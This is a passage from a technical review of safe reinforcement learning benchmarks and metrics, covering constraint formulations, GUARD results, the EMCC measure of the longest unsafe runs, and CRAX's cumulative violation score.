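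Ji and colleagues tabulate the return and cost of finished policies for all 54 tasks. For costs during training, they give only a bar chart that groups results into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe". They conclude from it that PPO-Lagrangian swings between the extremes more than CPO does, and that Stooke and colleagues' control terms reduce the share of results in the most unsafe band. The chart supports these comparisons but doesn't show the total cost of a training run.

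### GUARD and the cost of training

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept Safety Gym's three measures: final return, final episode cost and cost rate. It compared plain TRPO with seven algorithms designed for safety, with the target cost set to zero. Its appendix lists all three measures for 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, averaged over two seeds.

One of these tasks shows what the cost rate adds. A robot arm with three joints has to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazards:

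| Algorithm | Final return | Final episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 19.9 | 23.9 | 0.0293 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.0057 |
| TRPO with a safety layer | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.0115 |

A *safety layer* replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest action that a learned model predicts is safe. Its finished policy is safer than the Lagrangian method's, but it accumulated a total cost of about 69,000 over six million training steps, compared with about 34,000 for the Lagrangian method.

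This is probably because the safety layer needs data before it can predict costs, so Zhao and colleagues ran plain TRPO for the first third of training to collect it. If that phase had the same average cost per step as TRPO's whole run, it contributed 0.0293/3, or about 0.0098, to the cost rate of 0.0115. Two seeds are too few to settle a close comparison, but the result was similar when the same arm had to protect an area from moving targets. The safety layer finished that task with a lower episode cost than another Lagrangian-type method, 1.1 against 1.8, but its cost rate during training was 2.5 times as high.

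Of the 315 results for the seven safety algorithms, only one reached the target final cost of zero, to four decimal places. The safety layer algorithm achieved it on a drone task, where it also had the lowest return of any algorithm.

*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate measures for training and testing, arguing that each set reveals details the other misses. It also criticizes most published results for giving only single averages, which ignore how much a small number of training runs can vary, and it reports statistical uncertainty alongside the test results.

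### The forms of a constraint

All these benchmarks compare a policy's average episode cost with a limit, but a constraint can take other forms. Wachi and colleagues' survey describes seven formulations. The table below covers the main ones and adds *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *C* is the cost of one episode, $c_t$ is the cost of step *t*, and the designer chooses the limits *d* and $b_t$ and the probability *p*. The table counts later costs in full, although the survey's formulas discount them.

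| What the constraint limits | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average episode cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ |
| Probability of a costly episode | $\Pr[C>d]\le p$ |
| Average cost of the worst episodes | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ |
| Expected cost of each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le b_t$ for every *t* |
| Episode cost, with probability one | $\Pr[C\le d]=1$ |
| Cost of each step, with probability one | $\Pr[c_t\le b_t]=1$ for every *t* |

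The survey's own probability constraint limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this is the same as the constraint in the second row with *d* = 0. The last row is the generalized safe exploration problem that MASE is designed to solve.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, for example the worst 10%. One way to compute it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-z)\big]\Big\}$$

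The number *z* is a cutoff, and its best value is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest. The formula adds to this cutoff the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed it. CVaR is the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks toward zero.

### Ten episodes under each form

Suppose a policy produces ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Nine have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 200, because the robot spends steps 401 to 600 in a forbidden zone. A second policy spends 24 steps of every episode in the zone, at random times. Treat the ten episodes as an exact picture of each policy:

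| Condition | Nine episodes at 0, one at 200 | Every episode at 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 24, passes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 10%, fails | 0%, passes |
| Worst 10% average at most 25 | 200, fails | 24, passes |
| Expected cost of each step at most 0.025 | up to 0.1, fails | 0.024, passes |
| No episode above 25 | 200, fails | 24, passes |
| No unsafe step | 200 unsafe steps, fails | 240 unsafe steps, fails |

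The first policy passes only the average test. Its CVaR is 20/α when α is at least 0.1, so it would pass the third test only if the designer averaged over at least the worst 80% of episodes.

The second policy passes all but the last test, although it has more unsafe steps in total. Whether it is safer depends on how the harm accumulates. If each unsafe step wears down a machine by the same amount, the first policy does less damage. If 200 steps in a row destroy the machine and 24 scattered ones only scratch it, the second is much better.

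Real samples are less reliable than this example assumes. If a policy has a 10% chance of a bad episode, a sample of ten episodes contains no bad ones about 35% of the time, and the policy then passes every test. About 26% of the time the sample contains at least two bad episodes, so the measured average is 40 or more and the policy fails even the average test. Ten episodes can disprove a claim that no episode exceeds the limit, but they can't confirm it.

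### Converting one form into another

Some forms guarantee others. If no episode costs more than *d*, the worst episodes can't average more than *d*, and the average over all episodes is never higher than the average over the worst ones. For any α, therefore,

$$\Pr[C\le d]=1\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

A limit on CVaR also ensures that at most a share α of episodes exceed *d*. The reverse does not hold, because a probability limit does not restrict how far those episodes exceed *d*. If the one bad episode had a cost of 1,000 instead of 200, the probability of exceeding *d* would still be 10%, but the average cost would rise to 100.

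A limit on average cost gives some protection against high-cost episodes, since costs are never negative. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode's cost is at least *k* is at most the average divided by *k*. An average limit of 25 allows a cost of 200 or more in up to 12.5% of episodes.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to rewrite some forms exactly. A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states becomes an average limit if each visit costs 1. They give the general rule by which MASE turns an episode budget into a limit on every step, with η (eta) as the remaining budget:

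$$\eta_0=d,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad c_t\le\eta_t\ \text{ for every } t$$

When the discount γ is 1, later costs count in full. In the bad episode above, 25 unsafe steps use up a budget of 25, and the 26th breaks the limit. Tracking the budget this way works only because costs cannot be negative, so a later step never restores it.

The average form can be converted in a similar way, by requiring that the expected cost of each step not exceed the expected remaining budget. The first policy's budget starts at 25 and falls by 0.1 at each step from 401 on. It is still 5.1 just before step 600, so the policy passes, as it should. But this budget depends on what the policy has already spent. The same policy failed the per-step test in the table because that test uses a ceiling the designer can fix in advance, such as 0.025.

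A probability limit is harder to handle, and Wachi and colleagues give only a cautious substitute:

$$\Pr[\text{any unsafe step}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.1, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most 0.1. But limiting the expected number can be far stricter than necessary. Although the first policy has only a 10% chance of at least one unsafe step, its expected number is 20, which is 200 times the limit of 0.1.

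Some requirements fit none of these forms. The survey mentions rules in formal logic or ordinary language, as well as Moldovan and Abbeel's condition that the agent must be able to return home.

### Why the average form remains the usual choice

The main reason is mathematical convenience. An average of sums splits into separate parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]=J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$$

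For any fixed multiplier λ, the constrained problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward, so the Lagrangian method can use existing algorithms to work on it.

The other forms are harder to split into per-step penalties. Under a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds 25, the first 25 unsafe steps don't count by themselves, the 26th puts the episode over the threshold, and any further ones make no difference. The right penalty for a step therefore depends on the episode's running total, so the agent has to keep track of it. CVaR has the same difficulty, because only the cost above the cutoff *z* counts.

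Averages also make better use of data. In a rollout of 30 episodes, all 30 contribute to the average, but only three contribute to the worst 10%. CPO and most of its successors also use the average form, and Wachi and colleagues note that popular open-source libraries mostly implement either this form or a probability-one limit on episode cost. Stricter forms also tend to lower the return. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless consider limits on every step promising in the long run because they find them easier to handle than limits on a total.

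### When the constraint has to hold

Each condition in the table describes one policy, and the formula doesn't specify whether it applies only to the finished policy or to every policy during training. The strictness of a condition therefore doesn't determine whether it covers training.

In practice, the form of a constraint is closely linked to when safety is guaranteed. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that use the average form and learn by acting in their environment. Only one of them, DOPE, guarantees safety during training, compared with nine of the ten algorithms that limit the cost of every step with probability one. But Sauté RL, which limits the cost of every episode with probability one, has a guarantee only for the policy it converges to. Wachi and colleagues also count algorithms that learn entirely from stored data as safe during training, because they take no actions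 while learning.

Even a guarantee of safety during training depends on its assumptions. Wachi and colleagues list the original safety layer among the methods that are safe both during and after training. But when Zhao and colleagues tested their version of the layer on a four-legged robot, it finished with an episode cost of 46, compared with 8 for plain TRPO, and its cost rate was more than three times as high. They attribute this to the layer's linear model of cost, which becomes inaccurate when a robot's movements are complex.

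The form of a constraint also determines what anyone can check while the agent learns. If the policy changes after every episode, there is only one episode by which to judge each policy. If that episode has a cost of 200, the policy has violated a constraint that limits the cost of each episode to 25, but one episode isn't enough to tell whether the policy's average cost is above 25.

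## 2024: Measuring the longest run of unsafe steps

Episode cost, cost rate and CVaR (the average over the worst share of episodes) all start by adding up unsafe steps. A robot that spends 24 steps in a forbidden zone therefore has a cost of 24 whether it stays there continuously or enters briefly a dozen times. Eckel and colleagues objected that such totals treat one long violation and many brief ones as equal, and proposed a measure for training that depends on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

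They illustrate the complaint with two paths around a circular zone. The total costs are similar, but on one path the robot spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, and on the other it never stays longer than three. They prefer the path with short runs because they consider a long violation more harmful than a few occasional ones, and because they expect the agent to learn more about where the zone begins from steps near the edge.

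Whether one long run of unsafe steps is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. A motor can cool down between short overloads, but the first touch may do all the damage to a fragile vase.

### Expected maximum consecutive cost steps

Eckel and colleagues call their measure *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For an episode τ, let $m_\tau$ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. The score of a rollout *D* is the highest ratio among its episodes, and EMCC is the average of these scores over many rollouts:

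$$\mathrm{MCC}(D)=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}(D)\big]$$

A single average over a whole training run would mix the agent's clumsy start with its later behavior. Eckel and colleagues therefore calculate EMCC separately for three parts of training: the first 33% of steps, 33% to 66%, and 66% to 99%. Within each part they keep only the worst share α of the rollouts:

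$$\mathrm{EMCC}^{\alpha}_{\beta}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}(D)\;\big|\;\mathrm{MCC}(D)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\big]$$

Here β identifies the part of training, *D* is a rollout from that part, and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that separates the worst rollouts from the rest. All reported results use α = 0.1, meaning the worst 10% of rollouts.

To calculate it once by hand, take a rollout of three episodes, each 50 steps long:

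| Episode | Unsafe steps | Runs of unsafe steps | Longest run divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| B | 8 | 3, 3, 2 | 3/50 = 0.06 |
| C | 12 | 5, 4, 3 | 5/50 = 0.10 |

Episodes A and B have the same cost but very different ratios. Episode C has the highest cost, yet the rollout's score is 0.16 because of episode A. Suppose the first part of training contains 20 such rollouts, and the two highest scores are 0.40 and 0.30. These two rollouts are the worst 10%, so EMCC for this part is 0.35, and the rollout in the table does not affect it.

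An EMCC of 0.35 with 50-step episodes corresponds to a run of 17.5 unsafe steps. The lowest possible value is 0, and a value of 1 means that in each of the worst rollouts the robot was unsafe at every step of at least one episode.

### Circle2D

Eckel and colleagues also designed Circle2D, a small set of tasks for testing exploration quickly and showing the results on a map. The robot starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more reward the closer it is to the circle's center. The center is off limits, but a safe corridor leads into the circle from the left. The best safe route goes around the circle and into this corridor, with a discounted return of about −11 to −12. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

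| Level | Shape of the zone | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle with a corridor on the left | The robot cannot enter. A move into the zone has no effect and costs 1 |
| 1 | Same as level 0 | The robot can enter, and each step inside costs 1 |
| 2 | Additional openings cut into the circle | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | More openings than level 2 | Same as level 1 |

The extra openings are harmless traps. A robot that enters one gets closer to the center than it could outside the circle, but not as close as it could in the corridor. To find the corridor, it first has to back out and give up some reward.

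### Five algorithms on seven tasks

The comparison covers the four levels of Circle2D and three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointCircle1, a simple robot earns reward for circling but must stay within boundaries. In PointGoal1, it drives to a series of goals and avoids hazards. In HopperVelocity, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward but must obey a speed limit. The cost limit is 5 for Circle2D and 25 for the other tasks. Eckel and colleagues trained each of five algorithms for one million steps on Circle2D and ten million on the other tasks, with three seeds per task.

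| Algorithm | Data | How it limits cost | Episodes per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | On-policy | Adjustable penalty | 10 (20 on PointCircle1) |
| CPO | On-policy | Predicts the cost of each update | 10 (20 on PointCircle1) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | Adjustable penalty | 1 |
| SAC-LB | Off-policy | Smoothed logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply near the limit | 1 |
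| WCSAC | Off-policy | Adjustable penalty on the average cost of the worst half of outcomes | 1 |

The off-policy algorithms all build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Zhang and Bödecker, two of the three researchers, had helped develop SAC-LB, so the comparison is not entirely independent. Each cell below gives EMCC for the early, middle and late part of training:

| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
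|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-0 | 0.68, 0.54, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.52, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.41, 0.40 | 0.51, 0.41, 0.48 |
| Circle2D-1 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.43 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.53, 0.37, 0.25 |
| Circle2D-2 | 0.42, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.45, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.49 |
| Circle2D-3 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
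| PointCircle1 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.27, 0.48 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 |

Eckel and colleagues report that EMCC fell consistently for the on-policy algorithms but showed no clear trend for the off-policy ones, apart from occasional increases late in training. They conclude that on-policy algorithms explore most dangerously at the start, while off-policy algorithms keep returning to dangerous regions.

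The table supports a weaker version of this. The on-policy scores end lower than they began in 11 of 14 cases. The exceptions are both algorithms on Circle2D-0, and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. The off-policy scores end lower in nearly the same proportion of cases, 16 of 21, but they fall less steadily. The score never rises from one part of training to the next in 11 of the 14 on-policy cases, compared with only five of the 21 off-policy cases.

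### Equal cost rates, different runs

Circle2D-3 is the best example of what EMCC adds, because three algorithms had the same cost rate of 0.11, or about 110,000 unsafe steps in a million:

| | CPO | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, early | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, late | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Return of the finished policy | −19.22 | −14.02 | −15.40 |
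| Episode cost of the finished policy | 8.28 | 0 | 0.01 |

Late in training, CPO's score corresponds to a run of 10 unsafe steps and WCSAC's to a run of 25. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, even though the curves of average episode cost might suggest the opposite.

WCSAC can have long runs of unsafe steps and still meet a limit on average cost. If one episode in ten has 25 unsafe steps in a row and the rest have none, the average cost is 2.5, half the limit of 5, but EMCC is 0.50.

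After training, however, CPO's policy exceeded the cost limit and had the lowest return of the three, while the other two incurred almost no cost. A designer who trains in a simulator would therefore choose SAC-LB or WCSAC. CPO has the advantage only if the robot is at risk while it learns and long runs of unsafe steps do more damage than the same number of scattered ones.

On HopperVelocity, EMCC adds less new information, because the other measures also show that SAC-Lagrangian was far less safe than CPO. SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC score rose from 0.61 to 0.97, which means that in the worst episodes late in training the robot was over the speed limit almost continuously. Its cost rate was 0.72, compared with 0.12 for CPO, and its finished policy had an episode cost of about 265.

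### Is the fault in off-policy learning?

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* suggests that off-policy agents might keep breaking the limit because their cost estimates are too low. An off-policy agent picks actions partly because their estimated cost is low, which favors actions whose cost the network has underestimated. If two actions both have a true cost of 10 and the estimates are 8 and 12, the agent prefers the one estimated at 8. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also names underestimated cost as a key cause of persistent violations during training, though in constrained reinforcement learning generally.

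Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that the Lagrangian method's familiar swings around the limit are another cause. The agent may also have learned its reward estimates mostly from unsafe behavior, so the estimates may be unreliable once it behaves safely. Both explanations would fit scores that fall and then rise again, but neither paper measured EMCC.

The extreme result on HopperVelocity also did not recur when Liu and colleagues trained on the same task for one million steps with five seeds. SAC-Lagrangian's finished policies had an average episode cost of 17.1, within the limit of 25, while CPO's had 61.1. In the 2024 comparison, after ten million steps, SAC-Lagrangian's cost was 264.9 and CPO's was 18.7. Liu and colleagues note that on-policy methods may need more data to settle, which could account for CPO's higher cost in their shorter runs but does not explain why SAC-Lagrangian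 was so much less safe after longer training. SAC-Lagrangian's tuning or implementation probably matters, and the length of the run may too. All these figures are for finished policies, which can behave very differently from policies during training.

Evidence from training itself is also mixed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* includes three simulated driving tasks and counts collisions and departures from the road while the agent learns:

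| Task | On-policy: PPO-Lagrangian with control terms | Off-policy: SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,697 | 1,570 |
| Intersection | 4,969 | 1,755 |
| T-junction | 5,513 | 1,965 |

Here the off-policy algorithm caused less than half as many unsafe events. The result comes from one run per task and leaves out the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps. It also counts separate events, not how long they lasted, so it does not directly contradict the EMCC scores. The same paper's own off-policy algorithm kept training cost near or below the limit on speed-limited robots, including a hopper. Learning from stored data evidently does not have to lead to the behavior that Eckel and colleagues saw.

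### A low score for driving straight through

TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone in Circle2D, yet it had the lowest middle and late EMCC scores on levels 1, 2 and 3. Judged by EMCC alone, it was the safest explorer there.

The crossing takes about nine steps, which matches the score of 0.18 (9/50) on level 2. The finished policy's average episode cost on that level was 9.00, both over all test episodes and over the worst half, so every episode must have had the same cost. Its return was −4.23, much better than the −11 to −12 that the best safe route can earn. It is a tempting policy, as Xu and colleagues defined the term.

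The Lagrangian method should correct such a policy, since the penalty keeps rising while the cost of 9 is above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues observe that Lagrangian methods tend to ignore a constraint that is hard to satisfy. The shape of the task probably contributes, because the straight line is the shortest way across and a slightly bent path keeps the robot in the zone longer. The cost falls only if the robot gives up crossing or finds the much longer way around.

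Eckel and colleagues anticipate this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of average episode cost. If EMCC is low and stable while the average cost stays constant above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

That answers the objection for anyone who looks at both curves, and in this case the second curve shows the problem. But it also means EMCC cannot rank algorithms by itself. On Circle2D-2, SAC-LB caused about half as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian (cost rates of 0.11 and 0.21), but its late EMCC was 0.57, three times as high as TRPO-Lagrangian's. Which algorithm trained more safely depends on whether a brief crossing in nearly every episode does more harm than occasional long stays, which neither metric measures.

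Keeping only the worst rollouts adds to the difficulty. The score is 0.18 whether every rollout contains a nine-step crossing or only one in ten does, even though the second case has far fewer violations.

The measures conflict even more sharply on PointCircle1. SAC-Lagrangian's cost rate was 0.33 and CPO's was 0.05, so SAC-Lagrangian had more than six times as many unsafe steps. Its finished policy had an episode cost of 182, compared with 13 for CPO. Yet its EMCC was lower in the middle and late parts of training, at 0.26 and 0.21 against CPO's 0.35 and 0.29. One possible explanation is the task itself. A robot that ignores the boundaries and follows the full circle leaves the permitted strip and returns to it on every lap, which splits a large number of unsafe steps into many short runs.

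### One episode against ten

EMCC takes the worst episode in each rollout. The on-policy algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout, while the off-policy algorithms collected one. The worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode, even if all of them come from the same policy.

Suppose that in 2% of episodes the longest run takes up 0.8 of the episode, and in all the others 0.1. With one episode per rollout, the worst 10% of rollouts consists of the 2% that are bad and another 8% that are ordinary:

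$$\frac{2\times0.8+8\times0.1}{10}=0.24$$

With ten episodes per rollout, the chance that a rollout contains at least one bad episode is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx0.18$$

About 18% of rollouts then have a score of 0.8. This is more than enough to fill the worst 10%, so EMCC is 0.80. The robot's behavior hasn't changed, but EMCC is more than three times as high. With 20 episodes per rollout, a third of the rollouts contain a bad episode, and EMCC is still 0.80.

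The error always goes in the same direction. To see why, give every episode the score of the worst episode in its rollout. No episode's score falls, so the average of the worst 10% cannot fall either. Grouping a fixed set of episodes into larger rollouts of equal size can therefore raise EMCC or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. This makes it possible to say which comparisons would survive if all five algorithms were scored episode by episode:

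| Comparison | On-policy EMCC | Off-policy EMCC | With single episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and WCSAC, Circle2D-3, late | 0.20 | 0.50 | The gap stays or widens |
| CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, HopperVelocity, late | 0.18 | 0.97 | The gap stays or widens |
| TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, PointCircle1, middle | 0.77 | 0.26 | The gap may shrink or reverse |
| CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1, late | 0.19 | 0.10 | The gap may shrink or reverse |
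| TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-LB, HopperVelocity, early | 0.85 | 0.76 | The gap may shrink or reverse |

The finding that CPO had shorter runs than WCSAC on Circle2D-3 is therefore stronger, because CPO scored lower even though the grouping of episodes put it at a disadvantage. The same applies to the claim that SAC-Lagrangian explored less safely than both on-policy algorithms on Circle2D-1, where its finished policy had the lowest cost of the three. But the comparison of TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian on PointCircle1 is much weaker. Eckel and colleagues use it to argue that EMCC reveals a danger that doesn't show up in the cost curve, but the on-policy rollouts on this task contained 20 episodes, and the example with 2% bad episodes shows that grouping alone can produce a gap of this size.

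The fall in on-policy scores over training also becomes more convincing. Each algorithm kept the same rollout size throughout a task, so grouping episodes cannot create a trend by itself, though it can hide one. If the share of bad episodes in the example falls from 5% to 2%, the score drops from 0.45 to 0.24 with single episodes but stays at 0.80 with ten episodes per rollout. An on-policy score falls substantially only if the longest runs get shorter or the bad episodes become very rare.

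This problem does not affect comparisons within the on-policy pair or among the three off-policy algorithms. If the researchers kept the episode records, they could compare the two kinds of algorithm fairly without new training, either by treating every episode as its own rollout or by grouping ten successive episodes of an off-policy run.

### Dividing by the length of the episode

Episodes on HopperVelocity can end early, which is partly why Eckel and colleagues divide by episode length. A robot whose episode ends early has little time to accumulate cost, so its average episode cost can be misleadingly low. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episode cost than SAC-LB but also much shorter episodes. Eckel and colleagues call its EMCC of 0.85 "substantially higher" than SAC-LB's 0.76 and conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely.

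The difference of 0.09 is modest, and it comes from comparing the worst of ten episodes with single episodes. Dividing the longest run by the episode's length also distorts the scores. Suppose one robot's episode ends after 20 steps, including an unbroken run of 17 over the speed limit, and another's lasts 1,000 steps, including an unbroken run of 760. The first robot gets the worse score, 0.85 against 0.76, although the second was over the limit for more than 40 times as long.

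The ratio measures what share of an episode was unsafe, not how long the danger lasted. If a motor overheats after 100 steps above its rated speed, the number of those steps matters however long the episode is. If an episode ends early in an accident, such as a fall, the designer can give that accident its own cost.

The cost rate already corrects for short episodes, because it divides all costs by all steps. Over the whole of training, it was 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.73 for SAC-LB. Eckel and colleagues do not report a separate rate for early training, which would have directly tested their conclusion.

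### Brief but severe violations

EMCC counts every unsafe step equally, however bad it is, so driving slightly over the speed limit for ten steps gives a longer run than hitting a person once. This matters little on the seven tasks in the comparison if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, but real hazards vary in severity.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long violations lasted and how severe they were. They tested finished policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. In episodes where the robot exceeded a contact-force limit, the median longest run of steps over the limit was between one and four steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds. Objects the robot knocked out of place stayed displaced for a median of 42 to 47 steps, and objects it held at too steep an angle stayed tilted for a median of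 24 to 57.

Fan and colleagues conclude that severity is more informative than duration for contact force, while displacement and tilt accumulate over time. With a force limit of 200 newtons, one-step contacts at 201 and 500 newtons both count as runs of one step. In a 200-step episode, either contact would add only 0.005 to EMCC, while a bowl that stays slightly too far out of place for 20 steps (one second) would add 0.1. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far a violation exceeds its limit.

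Another weakness is that one safe step ends a run. If a robot spends 20 steps in an unsafe zone, leaves for one step and returns for another 20, its longest run is 20. Without the gap it would be 41. A single safe step may not be enough for a hot motor to cool or a person to get out of the way. This weakness would matter more if researchers trained agents to minimize EMCC, because an agent could keep it low by leaving the zone briefly at regular intervals. Eckel and colleagues propose to develop an objective based on the measure.

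### Statements that do not match the tables

Some of what Eckel and colleagues write about SAC-Lagrangian conflicts with their results. They write that its finished policies often had the highest episode cost, while its EMCC was among the lowest at every stage of training. However, its finished policy had the highest cost on only one of the seven tasks, PointCircle1. Its EMCC was low on PointGoal1 and for most of training on PointCircle1, but it was the highest of any algorithm on Circle2D-1 throughout training and on HopperVelocity in the middle and late stages. In the same paragraph as their claim about low EMCC, they also use SAC-Lagrangian's high EMCC on Circle2D-1 as an example.

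The accounts of TRPO-Lagrangian on Circle2D are inconsistent as well. In one passage the robot moves straight through the zone, and in another it tends to "bypass" the zone on the shortest path to the optimum. The costs of about 9 on levels 1 to 3 fit only the first description. The table also lists TRPO-Lagrangian's returns on levels 1 to 3 as 4.68, −4.23 and −4.41. The first is probably missing a minus sign, since the plotted returns for level 1 are negative.

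These errors do not affect the definition of EMCC, and the minus sign does not change any conclusion about safety. The statements about SAC-Lagrangian matter more, because a reader who relied on them would be wrong about which algorithm had the longest violations.

### Do violations near the edge teach more?

Eckel and colleagues also argue that short violations are more useful for learning. A robot that repeatedly crosses the edge of the unsafe zone experiences safe and unsafe steps close together, which should help its networks locate the boundary, while a robot deep inside the zone learns only that the interior is unsafe. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. One could test it by training two cost estimators on data with the same total cost, one with mostly edge violations and the other with mostly deep ones, and comparing their errors near the boundary.

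Their results for finished policies are mixed on this point. On Circle2D-1, SAC-LB explored along the edge and came closest to the best safe route. CPO also explored along the edge but failed to settle in the corridor and had the lowest return of the five. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the data.

EMCC also does not measure how close a violation is to the edge of the unsafe zone. On Circle2D-0 the robot cannot enter the zone, so every unsafe step is a push against the boundary. The late scores on that level were 0.69 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.63 for CPO, higher than any late score on the three levels where robots could enter it.

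## 2025 to 2026: Measuring overshoot, recovery time and variation between runs

EMCC records the longest unbroken violation within an episode, but not how far a policy's average cost exceeds the limit or how many updates pass before the policy meets the limit again. Papers from 2025 and 2026 propose measures for both. One also tests whether two or three training runs per algorithm are enough to rank the algorithms, an assumption behind many earlier comparisons.

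### CRAX and cumulative violation

Most safety benchmarks simulate their robots on ordinary processors, which limits how long and how often researchers can train. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole training loop onto a graphics processor. On three tasks shared with Safety-Gymnasium, their simulator ran 25 to 180 times as many steps per second. They estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

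CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Some resemble Safety Gym's, such as driving to goals past hazards. In others, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, or a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven safe methods with ten seeds for 500 million steps, 50 times as long as Ray and colleagues had trained the Point and Car robots. The cost limit is 25 per episode.

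No method was best in all 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian's finished policies met the limit in 23 of them but often had low returns. P3O, which multiplies its penalty for cost by a fixed factor while the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest safe return in eight combinations but met the limit in only 17.

For safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues define *cumulative violation*:

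$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\;C(t)-d\big)\,dt$$

*C*(*t*) is the average episode cost after *t* training steps, *d* is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Suppose the cost is 50 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, with a limit of 25. The excess is 25 for a fifth of the time and zero for the rest:

$$\frac{0.2\times25+0.8\times0}{25}=0.2$$

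This is Milosevic and colleagues' cost regret, averaged over training and divided by the limit.

A run with a steady cost of 30 also scores 0.2, although it never meets the limit. Like the cost rate, the score falls if training continues longer at a safe cost. A low score can also represent a lot of harm. Over 500 million steps (500,000 episodes of 1,000 steps), a score of 0.2 means 2.5 million units of cost above the limit.

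### Fast learners and their violations

Tomilin and colleagues compared cumulative violation and *reward efficiency* for four methods at the easiest level. Reward efficiency is the average return over training divided by the best final return any of the constrained methods reached on the task. An agent that earns nothing for the first half of training and the best final return throughout the second half scores 0.5.

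P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID, which adds Stooke and colleagues' control terms. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where violations occurred, all except Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues report this as seven of eight tasks, but their count includes two where no method ever exceeded the limit and all tied at zero. Even plain PPO finishes those two within the limit, so at this level they do not test safety.

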